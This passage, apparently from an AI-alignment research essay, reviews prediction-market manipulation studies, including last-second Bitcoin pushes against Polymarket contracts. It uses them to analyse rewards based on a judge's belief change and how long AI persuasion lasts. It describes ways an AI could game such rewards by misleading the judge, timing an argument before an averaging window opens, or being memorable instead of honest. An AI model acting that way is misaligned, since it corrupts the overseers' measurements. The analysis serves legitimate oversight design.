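The subsidy works only if traders can collect it. *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2004), an earlier draft, assumes that traders are indifferent to risk, so a likely profit is enough to make them bet heavily. There must also be information to find, and traders must suspect that a manipulator might be present. Those who don't will treat the manipulator's orders as new information.

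### Laboratory markets with paid manipulators

Hanson, Oprea and the economist David Porter tested the idea in a laboratory in 2006. They paid some traders a bonus that depended on an asset's median trading price. These traders made inflated offers, but prices were no less accurate, because the other traders allowed for this when deciding which offers to accept. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, note that prices in this experiment didn't fully combine the traders' information even without manipulators, so there was less accuracy to lose. The traders also knew that manipulators were present.

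An overseer who reads a judge's credence is like someone who watches a market without trading in it. Oprea, Porter and colleagues, in *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, asked uninformed observers to forecast an asset's value from its price alone. In some markets, some of the traders stood to gain if the observers' forecasts moved in a particular direction. These traders tried to move the price, but their attempts did not make the observers' forecasts less accurate.

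Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, got the opposite result with well-funded manipulators. Prices improved the forecasts of people watching the market when no manipulators were trading, but carried no information when they were, and inexperienced forecasters then tended to predict the opposite of the truth. So even in the laboratory, honest traders cannot always outbid a manipulator, and the outcome depends on how much money each side has.

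### Attacks that faded within hours

Attacks on real markets have often failed quickly. *Manipulating Political Stock Markets* (Rhode and Strumpf, 2006) uses records of every trade made over six weeks in the TradeSports market on the 2004 US presidential election. On 15 October, a single investor's sales drove the price of a contract on President Bush's re-election from 54 to 10 in about three minutes. Within another three minutes, the market's returns were statistically indistinguishable from normal. An earlier attack, on 13 September, lowered the price by 13 points over fourteen minutes, and the effect lasted about 45 minutes.

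The October attack may still have achieved its purpose. It took an investment of about $20,000 and got coverage in the *Wall Street Journal*, where a full-page advertisement would have cost $200,000. Anyone who formed an opinion from the price during those minutes, or from the news stories, may never have seen the correction.

Rhode and Strumpf also studied the large election betting market that operated in New York between 1880 and 1944, where party operatives bet openly. At its peak in 1916, people bet $158 million in 2000 dollars. Rhode and Strumpf searched newspapers for accusations that someone had bet to distort the odds, and found 19. In presidential races, the Democrat's price fell about 2 points when newspapers alleged pro-Republican manipulation, then recovered the next day. It rose about 12 points when they alleged pro-Democratic manipulation, and that rise mostly disappeared on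 the second day. With races for governor and mayor included, the rise was smaller but hadn't fully reversed after five days. This is weak evidence for or against self-correction, because a newspaper's accusation doesn't prove manipulation and real news could have caused some of the price changes.

An experimenter who makes the trades doesn't have this problem. During the 2000 presidential campaign, one of the two researchers made eleven planned trades on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small real-money exchange run by the University of Iowa. The researcher used a digit of the previous day's Dow Jones share index to choose which candidate to back, so the trades contained no information. They totaled $3,116, about 2% of all trading in these markets. The researcher traded late in the evening, when few people were watching and a price change had the best chance of lasting. On average, the return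 on the manipulated contracts rose by 4% in the first half hour. Half of that rise disappeared within two hours, and all of it within twelve.

The Iowa exchange offered two contracts on each candidate, one on winning the most votes and one on the share of the vote. If other traders had mistaken a manipulative push in one contract's price for real news, the price of the other should have moved too. It barely did, which suggests that the manipulation didn't change what they believed about the election.

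*How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) describes a still earlier experiment by the economist Colin Camerer. He made random bets on horses at racetracks where the odds depend on how much money each horse has attracted, then cancelled them about twelve minutes later. The effect on the odds seems to have vanished within about twenty minutes of the bet. But cancelling a bet takes its money back out, which reverses its direct effect on the odds without any help from other bettors. Camerer's result therefore shows that others didn't follow the false signal for long, but not that they would have corrected it if the money had stayed in.

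### Random bets on 817 markets

These studies led many economists to conclude that manipulation has little effect beyond a short transition. Rasooly and Rozzi tested this conclusion on a much larger scale using Manifold, a site where users create their own markets and trade in a play currency called mana. During the experiment, users could turn 100 mana into a $1 donation to charity, and the site ranked them by their earnings. Manifold's prices were well calibrated, meaning that events priced at 40% happened about 40% of the time.

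Between December 2023 and April 2024, Rasooly and Rozzi randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. In one group they bought "yes" until the price rose by 5 percentage points, in another they bought "no" until it fell by 5 points, and they left the third alone. They made only one bet in each market. They recorded prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days. Every market had at least ten traders, and they excluded any less than a week old or due to close within 30 days.

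The bets opened a 10-point gap between the "yes" and "no" groups. The average gap would have stayed at 10 points with no correction and closed with full correction.

| Time after the bet | Gap in points | 95% confidence interval | Share of the push left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 7.5 | 6.6 to 8.4 | 75% |
| 30 days | 6.9 | 5.1 to 8.6 | 69% |
| 60 days, all markets | 5.6 | 2.9 to 8.2 | 56% |
| 60 days, unresolved markets | 5.9 | 3.6 to 8.1 | 59% |

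The 60-day figures are less certain because real news had by then moved prices a long way in both directions, but they still rule out full correction. In the 46 markets that had already resolved, the bets had no detectable effect on the final price, which is expected because the actual outcome sets that price.

Correction also slowed down. A quarter of the original push disappeared in the first week, but only another 6% disappeared over the next three weeks. If a quarter of the remaining push had disappeared every week, 29% of the original would have been left after 30 days and 8% after 60.

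Rasooly and Rozzi's model helps explain this. Its traders dislike risk and have limited money, so each stops betting against a wrong price before it is fully corrected. In a simulation with 11 traders who disagreed widely about the event, only 40% of a 5-point push ever disappeared, compared with 82% with 61 traders. The push lasts longer if traders take the price as evidence and move their beliefs towards it. If they adopt the price entirely as their belief, nobody sees anything to correct and the whole push remains.

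The model predicts faster correction in markets with more traders, more activity and an outside source of probabilities. To identify markets with an outside source, Rasooly and Rozzi checked whether the same question appeared on Metaculus, another forecasting site. The table shows the share of the push that remained after one week.

| Feature of the market | With the feature | Without it |
|---|---|---|
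| Some trading in the previous 24 hours | 49% | 81% |
| Same question on Metaculus | 53% | 77% |
| More traders than the median | 67% | 83% |
| More comments than the median | 69% | 84% |
| More total trading than the median | 69% | 81% |

All five differences are in the direction the model predicts, but only the difference for recent trading is significant at the 5% level. Rasooly and Rozzi didn't assign these features at random, so something else about busy markets might explain the faster correction. Even among the quarter of markets with the most traders, 63% of the push remained after a week.

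The researchers think their results understate the danger, because a real manipulator could bet repeatedly in the same market and vary the amounts. They also suspect that the pushes lasted partly because they were small. Traders are more likely to be suspicious when a price falls by 44 points in three minutes than when it moves from 50% to 55%. The researchers didn't vary the size of the push, so this explanation is a guess.

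### The same test with real money

One objection is that people don't try very hard to win play money. In September 2024, Manifold introduced markets in a second currency that users could exchange for dollars at about one to one, less a 5% fee on withdrawals. Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment on 110 of these markets between December 2024 and February 2025. They had no control group and moved each price up or down by 4 points, so the gap between the two groups started at 8 points.

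After one day, 73% of the gap remained, and 58% remained after six days. Manifold closed the real-money markets before some of them had run for a week, but in the 89 that had, 44% of the gap remained on the seventh day. These estimates are very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval at six days of roughly 22% to 93%.

Correction therefore seems to have been faster with real money, but this may be because the real-money markets were busier. When Rasooly and Rozzi looked only at markets with some trading in the previous day, the effect of the manipulation faded about equally fast in both kinds of market. A market with plenty of money in it can still correct slowly if nobody is trading.

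### Accurate prices that decision makers distrusted

A correct price is useful only to people who believe it. Choo and colleagues tested whether people trust a market that someone might be manipulating. Each session had eight traders and four managers. In each round, one of three states, X, Y or Z, was true. The experimenters ruled out one false state for half the traders and the other false state for the other half, so together the traders had enough information to identify the true one. The traders then had two minutes to trade three contracts, one for each state, that paid out only if their state was true.

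The managers saw every transaction price and voted on a policy. A policy that matched the true state earned each manager 400 points, a wrong one lost them 400, and keeping the status quo earned them 100. A manager therefore needed to be at least 62.5% sure of a state before voting for its policy. In some rounds, two of the traders were manipulators, who would earn 1,000 points if the managers chose a policy the manipulators knew was wrong. In half the sessions, everyone knew whether a round included manipulators. In the other half, the managers and ordinary traders knew only that there was a 50% chance.

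The next table covers only the rounds without manipulators. The earnings are averages and assume that each manager's own vote decided the policy.

| | Everyone knew there were none | Managers suspected some |
|---|---|---|
| True state had the highest price | 92.9% | 95.2% |
| Managers voted with the highest price | 89.3% | 75.6% |
| Earnings from always following the price | 343 | 374 |
| Earnings from their actual votes | 312 | 237 |

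Suspicion did not make the market worse at identifying the true state, but it cost the managers more than a third of what they could have earned. After each round they learned the true state and whether manipulators had been present, yet Choo and colleagues found no sign that the managers' voting changed with experience.

Real manipulators did make prices less accurate. The true state had the highest price in 75% of rounds when everyone knew about the manipulators, and in 68% when they only suspected them. Managers would still have beaten the status quo on average by following the highest price, but their actual votes did worse than the status quo, partly because many voted against the market's favourite. This was a mistake when prices were clear, since in rounds with manipulators where the highest price was at least four times the next, it belonged to the true state in 25 cases out of 28.

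An overseer who warns a judge about manipulation might cause similar losses, because the judge could start rejecting sound arguments along with misleading ones. This is only an analogy, since the managers read prices and nobody argued with them. But it is a reason to measure whether a warning makes judges reject sound arguments, as well as how much manipulation it prevents.

### Who was there to correct the price

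The studies disagree less than they seem to, because they tested markets with very different levels of activity. In the Iowa experiment, about a thousand active investors were following one election. The TradeSports market on the 2004 election attracted more than $15 million in trades. Manifold had around 10,000 active users, but they were spread over more than 2,000 markets, and the average market in the experiment had attracted 27 traders by the time of the experimental bet. Many of those traders had probably stopped following the market after placing a bet.

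The reward for correction differed even more. Rhode and Strumpf estimate that the investor behind the October 2004 attack would have lost over 10% by buying the contracts back immediately. On $20,000, that would have given the traders on the other side more than $2,000. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded markets where their push would have cost more than 200 mana, or $2. Under the pricing formula Manifold used, a trader who knew that the original price of 50% was right could spend 181 mana to reverse a 200-mana push and expect to gain about 10 mana, or ten cents, paid when the market resolves, perhaps months later. For an average push in the real-money follow-up, the same calculation gives about 60 cents.

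Pay can't be the whole explanation, though. Reversing one of the Iowa trades can't have earned anyone much more than ten dollars, yet people did it overnight. They were already watching the market, and they had polls and news to compare the price with. On Manifold, a trader who returned to an obscure market and found it at 55% often had no other evidence, and may have assumed that someone had new information.

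Traders also have to understand what they are trading. The Iowa contract on the winner of the 2000 election paid out on the popular vote, which Bush lost. When television networks announced in the early hours that he had won the Electoral College, the price of his contract rose to nearly a dollar. Official vote counts soon showed that it was close to worthless, but the price didn't fully correct until the next day. Rhode and Strumpf think traders had misunderstood the rule. Anyone who read it carefully could have made a large profit, at a time when more people were watching than ever.

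In the experiment by Choo and colleagues, some traders had a reason to correct the price but couldn't convince the others. Suppose the true state is Y. The two manipulators and two honest traders know that X is false, and the other four know that Z is false. Everyone can see from early prices that Z is unlikely, so the two honest traders can work out that Y is true and start buying it. The manipulators buy X just as eagerly. The honest pair can match the manipulators' bids but not overwhelm them, so the remaining four see two people bidding for each state and can't tell which pair is honest.

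A judge's credence has fewer potential correctors than even a quiet Manifold market. Strangers can't trade against it, and nobody gains by moving it back unless the overseer rewards them for it. The correction can come from an opposing debater with a turn left, new evidence, or the judge's own checking. Waiting helps only by allowing time for one of these to happen. If there is a 25% chance each day that someone shows the judge what was wrong with an argument, the false belief has a 13% chance of lasting a week. If nobody is going to show the judge the error and the judge isn't going to look for it, an AI rewarded according to the judge's credence a year later will still be rewarded for the manipulation.

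## What happened when a market settled on an average price

Contracts that settle on an asset's price resemble belief-change rewards more closely than election contracts do, because traders can change the payout by trading the asset.

Kumar and Seppi (1990), in *Future Manipulation With "Cash Settlement"*, analysed this problem for futures, which are agreements to trade something later at a price agreed now. Many futures settle in cash, which means the loser pays the winner the difference between the agreed price and the market price on the final day. In their model, an investor with no inside knowledge profits on average by buying futures, then buying the asset just before settlement to raise its market price. As more manipulators join, this profit falls to zero, but their trades still affect how easily everyone else can buy and sell. Zhang (2021), in *Competition and Manipulation in Derivative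 Contract Markets*, shows that manipulating settlement prices can leave every trader worse off.

### A five-minute bet on Bitcoin

On 12 February 2026 the prediction market Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin's price after five minutes is at or above its starting level, and nothing otherwise. A new round begins every five minutes, day and night. In *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Dai, Jia and Yu (2026) examined whether traders were moving Bitcoin's price to win these bets.

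A service called Chainlink supplies the starting and closing prices by combining prices from many exchanges. A manipulator can move this combined price without trading on every exchange. A large purchase on Binance, the biggest exchange, raises the price there, and traders who profit from price gaps between exchanges then move the other prices closer to it. Until August 2026, the contract settled on a single Chainlink price at the end of each round.

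In a typical round, people traded about 105,000 of these $1 contracts, while $3.15 million of Bitcoin changed hands on Binance. A manipulator doesn't have to match all that trading, because Bitcoin's price typically moved by only 0.066% in five minutes, or $66 at a price of $100,000, and in many rounds it moved less.

Suppose Bitcoin starts a round at $100,000 and stands at $99,990 with ten seconds left. A trader holds 10,000 "up" contracts, bought at 50 cents each, and is about to lose $5,000. The trader buys $1.7 million of Bitcoin, which lifts the price to $100,010, and the contracts pay $10,000. If the trader then sells the Bitcoin for 0.02% less than it cost, the loss on the Bitcoin is only $340, plus fees.

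### Why a longer contract gives a manipulator fewer chances

Dai and colleagues model the two markets as a short game. For someone who buys an "up" contract, it runs as follows.

1. A manipulator or an ordinary trader buys the contract for 50 cents. Nobody else can tell which of them it was.
2. Someone buys or sells Bitcoin. Some of these traders know what it is really worth, so a purchase moves the price above its starting level and a sale moves it below.
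3. One more Bitcoin order arrives just before the close. A manipulator who holds the contract does nothing if the price is already above its starting level, but buys Bitcoin if the price is below it.
4. The dealer who quotes Bitcoin prices can't distinguish this purchase from an informed one. Because it might be a push, the dealer raises the price by less than usual.
5. The contract settles on the resulting price plus a small random error, which represents trading on other exchanges.

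The dealer's suspicion limits manipulation, since pushes become less effective as they become more common, but it also hurts ordinary buyers of the contract. In an example from Dai and colleagues, informed traders place 30% of ordinary Bitcoin orders, and their formulas imply that manipulators make about 4% of contract purchases. Without manipulators, a late purchase after an early sale would return the price to exactly its starting level, where the contract is worth 50 cents. With manipulators, the price stops slightly short and the contract is worth about 37 cents. Overall, an ordinary buyer's chance of winning falls from 50% to 47%, while a manipulator makes about 5 cents per contract after paying for the push.

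The price of Bitcoin also becomes less informative in this model, unlike in Hanson and Oprea's, where manipulators attract more informed traders. Dai and colleagues keep the supply of informed traders fixed, and the manipulator's order takes the place of one that might have contained information. Their assumption seems more realistic for a ten-second push, although trading firms could prepare for daily pushes.

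Dai and colleagues model longer contracts by adding more ordinary Bitcoin orders before the close. A push can move the price only a limited amount, so it changes the result only if the price is still near its starting level. In the model, the price is that close when the numbers of purchases and sales are equal or differ by one.

If informed traders place 30% of orders and the rest are random, 65% of orders go in the direction of Bitcoin's true value. After two orders, the chance of one purchase and one sale is 2 × 0.65 × 0.35, or about 46%. The chance of equal numbers is 15% after ten orders, 7% after twenty and 1% after fifty. Similarly, a single basket is more likely to decide a five-minute basketball game than a forty-eight-minute one. The manipulator still buys contracts and pushes whenever a push would decide the result, but those opportunities become rarer as the number of orders grows.

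### Trading in the final ten seconds

Dai and colleagues divided each round into thirty ten-second intervals and measured net order flow on Binance, the gap between the dollar value of buy orders and sell orders. They compared the first 56 days of the five-minute contract with 100 days in 2025, before Polymarket offered any contract of this type. Net order flow in the final ten seconds, relative to the rest of the round, was about 50% higher after the launch than in 2025. Price movements in those seconds were 15% larger.

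Some other change in Bitcoin trading could have coincided with the launch, so Dai and colleagues looked separately at rounds whose result was still open near the end, when manipulators should push hardest. In these near-even rounds, about 6% of the total, the "up" contract cost between 40 and 60 cents with ten seconds left. The late rise in order flow was about 3.9 times as large in them as in the other rounds.

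Within ten seconds after the close, Bitcoin's price reversed about a quarter of its final movement in near-even rounds and about a tenth in the others. No such reversal occurred in 2025. Real news would have a lasting effect on the price, so the reversal suggests that some of the late trading was not based on new information.

About three-quarters of the movement in near-even rounds remained, and almost none of that disappeared over the next twenty seconds. The three-quarters figure is an average across both pushes and ordinary trades, so we can't tell from it how much of a single push lasted.

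Market makers, who offer to buy and sell throughout the day, behaved as if they expected attempts to push the price. As a near-even round closed, the amount they offered to trade near the current price rose by about 19% on Binance but fell by about 64% on Polymarket. Selling Bitcoin to a manipulator is fairly safe because the manipulator knows nothing special about its value, but selling them a Polymarket contract is dangerous because they may be about to make it win.

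### How often a push changed the result

Dai and colleagues identified the largest pushes by dividing net order flow in the final ten seconds of each round by its typical level earlier in that round. They labelled the top tenth, 1,613 of 16,073 rounds, as manipulated. Order flow in the last ten seconds of these rounds averaged $1.7 million, compared with $18,000 in a typical ten seconds earlier in the round. These rounds were more common at night and at weekends, when fewer people trade Bitcoin and the same amount of money moves the price further.

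The table shows how often the less likely side won when a large late push favoured it. The first column gives the price of the more likely side with ten seconds left.

| Price of the favourite | Underdog wins with a push | Underdog wins in other rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 60 cents | 65% | 41% |
| 60 to 70 cents | 68% | 29% |
| 70 to 80 cents | 54% | 18% |
| 80 to 90 cents | 54% | 9% |
| 90 cents or more | 34% | 1% |

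A favourite priced at 90 cents or more therefore lost about one time in three when someone pushed against it, and one time in a hundred otherwise.

This is good evidence that large late trades changed results, but weaker evidence of why people made them. A big sale lowers the price of Bitcoin whatever the seller's motive. When the favourite was at 90 cents or more, 304 of the large late trades went against it and 300 went in its favour. A manipulator in the model would never pay to help a side that is already winning, whereas traders with no interest in the contract would produce an even split. However, some people holding the favourite may have been defending it against a push they expected.

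### Identifying manipulators by their profits

Polymarket records every trade, and the digital wallet that made it, on a public blockchain, so Dai and colleagues could calculate what each wallet earned. They classed a wallet as a manipulator if it traded in at least five high-push rounds and made at least $2,000 from them in total. Of about 243,000 wallets, 821 met both criteria. They made $8.2 million in high-push rounds and only about $90,000 in all other rounds. Ordinary traders lost $7.6 million in the high-push rounds, and market makers lost $0.6 million.

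The classification depends on profit, not observed intent. The wallets aren't matched to Binance accounts, so it is unknown whether their owners made the pushes. The lack of profit in other rounds doesn't prove manipulation either, because even if everyone traded at random, the biggest winners in one set of rounds would have made roughly nothing elsewhere.

These profits also leave out Polymarket's fees and the cost of pushing on Binance. But the wallets made an average of $5,096 per high-push round, and someone who sells $1.7 million of Bitcoin for 0.01% less than they paid loses $170. Pushing could have been very profitable even if the price fell back by several times that percentage.

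### Whether hedging explains the late trades

Some of the late trades might have been hedges. A market maker who has sold "up" contracts loses money if Bitcoin rises, and can offset that risk by buying Bitcoin. These purchases could lift the price past its starting level without anyone intending to change the result.

Dai and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this explanation. First, when one side is almost certain to win, a small movement in Bitcoin hardly changes the value of the contract, so a market maker has little to hedge. Yet large trades against the favourite overturned a third of these rounds. Second, market makers took on their risk gradually. In rounds that ended with a large purchase of Bitcoin, they had sold a net 1,350 or so "up" contracts by the start of the final ten seconds. If they had been hedging as they sold, purchases on Binance would have grown gradually too. But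 total net order flow was still close to zero 215 seconds into the round, and about $1.7 million arrived in the last ten seconds.

Perhaps they waited until the last moment to hedge. Dai and colleagues dismiss this because the 1,350 contracts could lose at most about $1,400, far less than $1.7 million. But that compares a possible loss with the full value of a holding. A $1.7 million Bitcoin holding gains about $1,400 if the price rises by 0.08%, close to a typical five-minute movement. A last-minute hedge of this size is therefore conceivable in near-even rounds, and the price could fall back afterwards just as it would after a push. The nearly decided rounds are harder to explain as hedging.

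### Fifteen minutes instead of five

Polymarket had offered a fifteen-minute version of the contract since October 2025, with the same settlement rule. That version closes on the quarter-hour, when automated Bitcoin trading may bunch together anyway. Dai and colleagues therefore compared quarter-hour marks with other five-minute marks before and after the fifteen-minute contract launched, using only data from before the five-minute contract began. They estimate that the fifteen-minute contract raised net order flow in the final ten seconds by about 7%, compared with 50% for the five-minute contract. They detected no increase in the size of price movements and no additional reversal.

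The model predicts the direction of this difference but explains only part of it. About 4% of fifteen-minute closes were near even, compared with 6% of five-minute closes, so a manipulator had somewhat fewer chances. But when a chance arises in the model, the manipulator pushes just as reliably as in a short contract. In the data, the late rise in order flow was only about 1.27 times as large in near-even fifteen-minute rounds as in other fifteen-minute rounds, compared with 3.9 times for five-minute rounds.

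An appendix suggests that the fifteen-minute contract became less safe after the five-minute one launched. At 132 quarter-hour closes, the fifteen-minute contract was near even and the five-minute one wasn't. The late rise in order flow was about three times as large at these closes as at quarter-hours when neither contract was near even, and about 38% of the final price movement reversed, compared with 16%. A fifteen-minute horizon may therefore offer less protection than the first comparison implies. Perhaps traders learned to push the price on the five-minute contract and then tried it on the longer one.

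### The switch to a 60-second average

Dai and colleagues posted the first version of their study on 30 June 2026, and Bloomberg reported on it on 15 July. Polymarket announced a new settlement rule on 30 July. According to Polymarket's *Predictions Changelog* (2026), the five-minute contract began using 30-second averages on 7 August and 60-second averages on 14 August, for both the starting and closing prices. The averages are time-weighted, so each moment in the window counts equally.

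Suppose a manipulator raises the price of Bitcoin by $60 for the last ten seconds of a round. Under the old rule, the closing price rises by $60. Under the 60-second rule, those ten seconds are only a sixth of the window, so the closing price rises by $10. To raise it by $60, the manipulator has to keep the price up by $60 for the whole minute or raise it by $360 for the last ten seconds.

Dai and colleagues compared the 79 days before the switch with the first 79 days of the 60-second rule, leaving out the week of 30-second averages. They used the same threshold for a high-push round in both periods.

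| | Single price, 20 May to 6 August | 60-second average, 14 August to 31 October |
|---|---|---|
| Late order flow compared with 2025 | 30% higher | 13% higher |
| Late rise in near-even rounds, relative to others | 3.3 times | No detectable difference |
| Extra price reversal in near-even rounds | 18 percentage points | No detectable difference |
| Favourite at 90 cents or more loses, with a push against it | 27% | 2.5% |
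| Favourite at 90 cents or more loses, other rounds | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| Profit per high-push round, same wallets | $3,168 | $6 |

For the 60-second averaging period, they identified the favourite and the near-even rounds 60 seconds before the close instead of ten, because with ten seconds left, five-sixths of the closing average is already fixed and few rounds are still in doubt.

The last row shows the profits of 921 wallets that met the definition of a manipulator in the 79 days before the switch. They made $7.4 million in high-push rounds during that time but only about $8,000 in such rounds afterwards, even though 323 of them kept trading, in about 1,850 rounds each.

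A manipulator could adapt by spreading purchases over the whole minute. Dai and colleagues found slightly more order flow in the first half of the window than before, with increases of up to about 9%. The increase was no larger in near-even rounds than in others. They then used net order flow over the full minute to identify a new set of high-push rounds. Favourites at 90 cents or more lost 8.8% of these rounds when the flow went against them, compared with 1.8% of other rounds. Real news also brings large orders and moves the average, so these upsets may not be the result of manipulation.

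The profits in these rounds showed little sign of adaptation. Winning wallets gained a total of about $5,700 per round, almost the same as the $5,600 in other rounds. The 184 wallets that met the profit rule made $1.1 million in the new high-push rounds, but they made $3.5 million in the far more numerous ordinary rounds, so they don't seem to have depended on pushes.

### Other possible reasons for the fall in profits

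The drop from $3,168 to $6 probably exaggerates the effect of averaging. Dai and colleagues chose the 921 wallets because they had made money before the switch. Some had probably profited by luck, and their profits would have fallen under any rule. To measure that decline, one could choose wallets by their spring profits and follow them through the early summer, when the old rule still applied.

A fairer comparison uses two groups chosen in the same way. Before the switch, 921 wallets met the profit rule and made $7.4 million in about 2,300 high-push rounds. Afterwards, 184 wallets met it and made $1.1 million in a similar number of high-push rounds, this time defined by order flow over the full minute. Both totals include some luck, but the large gap suggests that luck doesn't explain most of the earlier profits.

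Other things changed around the same time. Polymarket sped up order matching on 24 July. On 17 August it cut a delay on some incoming orders in its crypto markets from 250 milliseconds to 50, then raised it to 150 on 4 September. These changes could affect who profits from trading in the last seconds. Manipulators may also have stopped because the press had reported on them. The average amount traded per round on Polymarket fell from $35,600 to $22,600, leaving less money to win, though the new rule may have caused some of that fall.

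Polymarket moved its other crypto contracts of this type to averages at the same time, so none stayed on the old rule as a comparison. The contrast between near-even rounds and other rounds helps, because a change that affected all rounds equally can't explain why the late rise in order flow disappeared specifically in near-even rounds, where a push could change the outcome. But publicity could have had that effect by discouraging manipulators. Averaging is the simplest explanation for the whole pattern, though the study can't show how much of the change it caused. The study also covers less than three months of the new rule, and manipulators may find a way around it later.

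### From a market price to a judge's credence

A reward based on a judge's credence has a similar structure to the Bitcoin contract.

| Bitcoin contract | Belief-change reward |
|---|---|
| Price of Bitcoin | Judge's credence |
| Large purchase just before the close | Misleading argument just before the reading |
| Holding "up" contracts | Earning a reward for a higher credence |
| Settlement on a single price | Reward from a single reading |
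| Settlement on a 60-second average | Reward from an average of several readings |
| Traders who move the price back | An opposing debater, new evidence or the judge's own checking |

A market trader and an AI differ most in what they give up to manipulate the outcome. Averaging makes manipulation more expensive in a market because the trader has to keep buying for longer to hold the price up. An AI may lose no reward by making an argument, unless the overseer deducts some for length or for the number of turns. Once the judge believes the argument, the AI doesn't need to do anything more to keep the judge's credence high.

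Suppose an overseer averages a judge's credence over 60 seconds. The judge starts at 0.5, and a misleading argument raises the credence to 0.9 for the last ten seconds. The average is about 0.57, so the AI gains much less than it would from a single final reading. But if the AI makes the same argument just before the window opens, and the judge doesn't come to doubt it, the average is 0.9. Speaking a minute earlier takes the AI no extra effort, whereas a Bitcoin trader would have to hold up the price for the whole minute.

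A market also has outside traders, who can reverse part of a push on Bitcoin's price within ten seconds. A judge may be alone with the AI, and even one who would eventually notice the mistake may need hours, long after a 60-second averaging window would have closed.

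## How long a persuaded judge stays persuaded

If an overseer waits a month instead of a minute before measuring the judge's beliefs, misleading and sound arguments will probably both have lost some of their effect, because people forget much of what they hear. Waiting favours honesty only if misleading arguments lose their effect faster than sound ones.

### Why the rates of fading have to differ

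Suppose an honest argument would raise a judge's credence from 0.5 to 0.7, and a misleading one would raise it to 0.9. Under the signed-change rule, the arguments earn 0.2 and 0.4. If the reward is instead measured a month later, when 40% of each effect remains, they earn 0.08 and 0.16. The misleading argument still earns twice as much, so training still favours it. Some training algorithms divide rewards by how widely they vary, which cancels the shrinkage. With other algorithms, the delay makes learning harder because the gap between the rewards shrinks while random errors in the judge's reports stay the same size. At 40% of its original size, the gap takes about six times as many readings to detect.

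In general, suppose the honest argument moves the credence by a and keeps a share h of that effect, while the misleading one moves it by b and keeps a share m. The honest argument earns more at the later reading if h × a is greater than m × b, which means

m/h < a/b

In the example a/b is 0.5, so the honest argument gets more reward only when the share of the misleading argument's effect that remains is less than half the share that remains of the honest one's. If the honest effect halves every 60 days and the misleading effect every 20, the two arguments get the same reward after 30 days. After 60 days the honest one gets 0.1 and the misleading one 0.05. If both effects halve every 60 days, the misleading argument gets twice the reward however long the delay.

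### How persuasive falsehoods are at first

The more persuasive false arguments are at first, the faster their effect has to fade. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues measured this initial persuasiveness with 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026). Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI that argued either for it or against it. A fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false, so arguing for a theory nearly always meant arguing for a falsehood.

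In the first of four experiments, the AI was a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. The difference between the two effects was not statistically significant. On these figures, for a delayed reward to favour the truth, the share of its effect that false persuasion keeps would only have to be less than 89% of the share that true persuasion keeps. Claude Opus 4.6 moved belief by 23.2 points towards the theory and 17.1 away from it, which lowers the threshold to 74%. Gemini 3 Pro was more persuasive when arguing for the truth, so no delay is needed.

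*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) also reports no evidence that AI assistants were more persuasive when they argued for true answers. Measuring the judge's beliefs straight after the conversation therefore can't be relied on to favour honesty. A fairly small difference in how quickly persuasion fades for true and false answers could change which side earns more reward, but it is much less clear whether that difference exists.

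### What happened weeks and months later

The best-known study to measure how long persuasion lasts tested persuasion toward the truth. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo argue against conspiracy theories that people already believed. Belief fell by about 20% among the 2,044 believers in the main analyses, which covered two experiments. Only the first experiment, with 748 people after screening, included follow-ups, at ten days and two months, and the effect was still there at two months.

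These figures come from corrected data that Costello and colleagues released in September 2026, after *Science*, which published the study, issued a warning about it. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. Costello and colleagues report that the corrected results match the originals in direction, statistical significance and approximate size.

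Persuading people of something true can also affect how they interpret later events. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports an experiment with 789 American adults who suspected a plot behind the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. In the days after the attempt, some talked to an AI that tried to debunk their suspicions, while others discussed something irrelevant or read a fact sheet. Two months later, after a second attempt on Trump's life, those who had talked to the debunking AI had about half the odds of believing that only a select few would ever know the truth about the new attempt. If persuading people of something false has a similar effect, a misled judge may misread the evidence that an overseer is waiting for.

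How long a true belief lasts can depend on how it was taught. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) found that a conversation with an AI tutor initially corrected people's misconceptions better than a textbook passage did, but lost much of its lead within two months. The textbook's smaller effect was more stable. Both methods taught the truth, but the researchers suggest that the tutor's explanations may have been easy to follow without prompting much deeper thought. An AI rewarded for what a judge believes later might therefore learn to be memorable instead of honest.

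Political persuasion seems to fade faster. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, in which AI models argued for positions on 707 political issues. In the first experiment, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

The longest follow-up is in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared AI with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional canvassers, on British policy questions. Five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 of the people the AI or human persuaders had tried to persuade rated their views again. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), about 14% of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3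 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Together, the two political studies suggest that persuasion fades more slowly as time passes. If 40% of an effect survived each month, only about 0.01% would survive ten months, far less than the 14% that remained. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and issues. But if most of the fading happens early, an overseer who has already waited a month gains little from waiting another six months.

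The 2026 study also casts doubt on one reason to expect misleading arguments to fade quickly. AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as human persuaders did. Hackenburg and colleagues had thought its effect might fade faster, because psychologists have found that attitudes people form without much thought tend to be less durable, and AI sent messages of about 300 words almost instantly, which left people little chance to think of objections.

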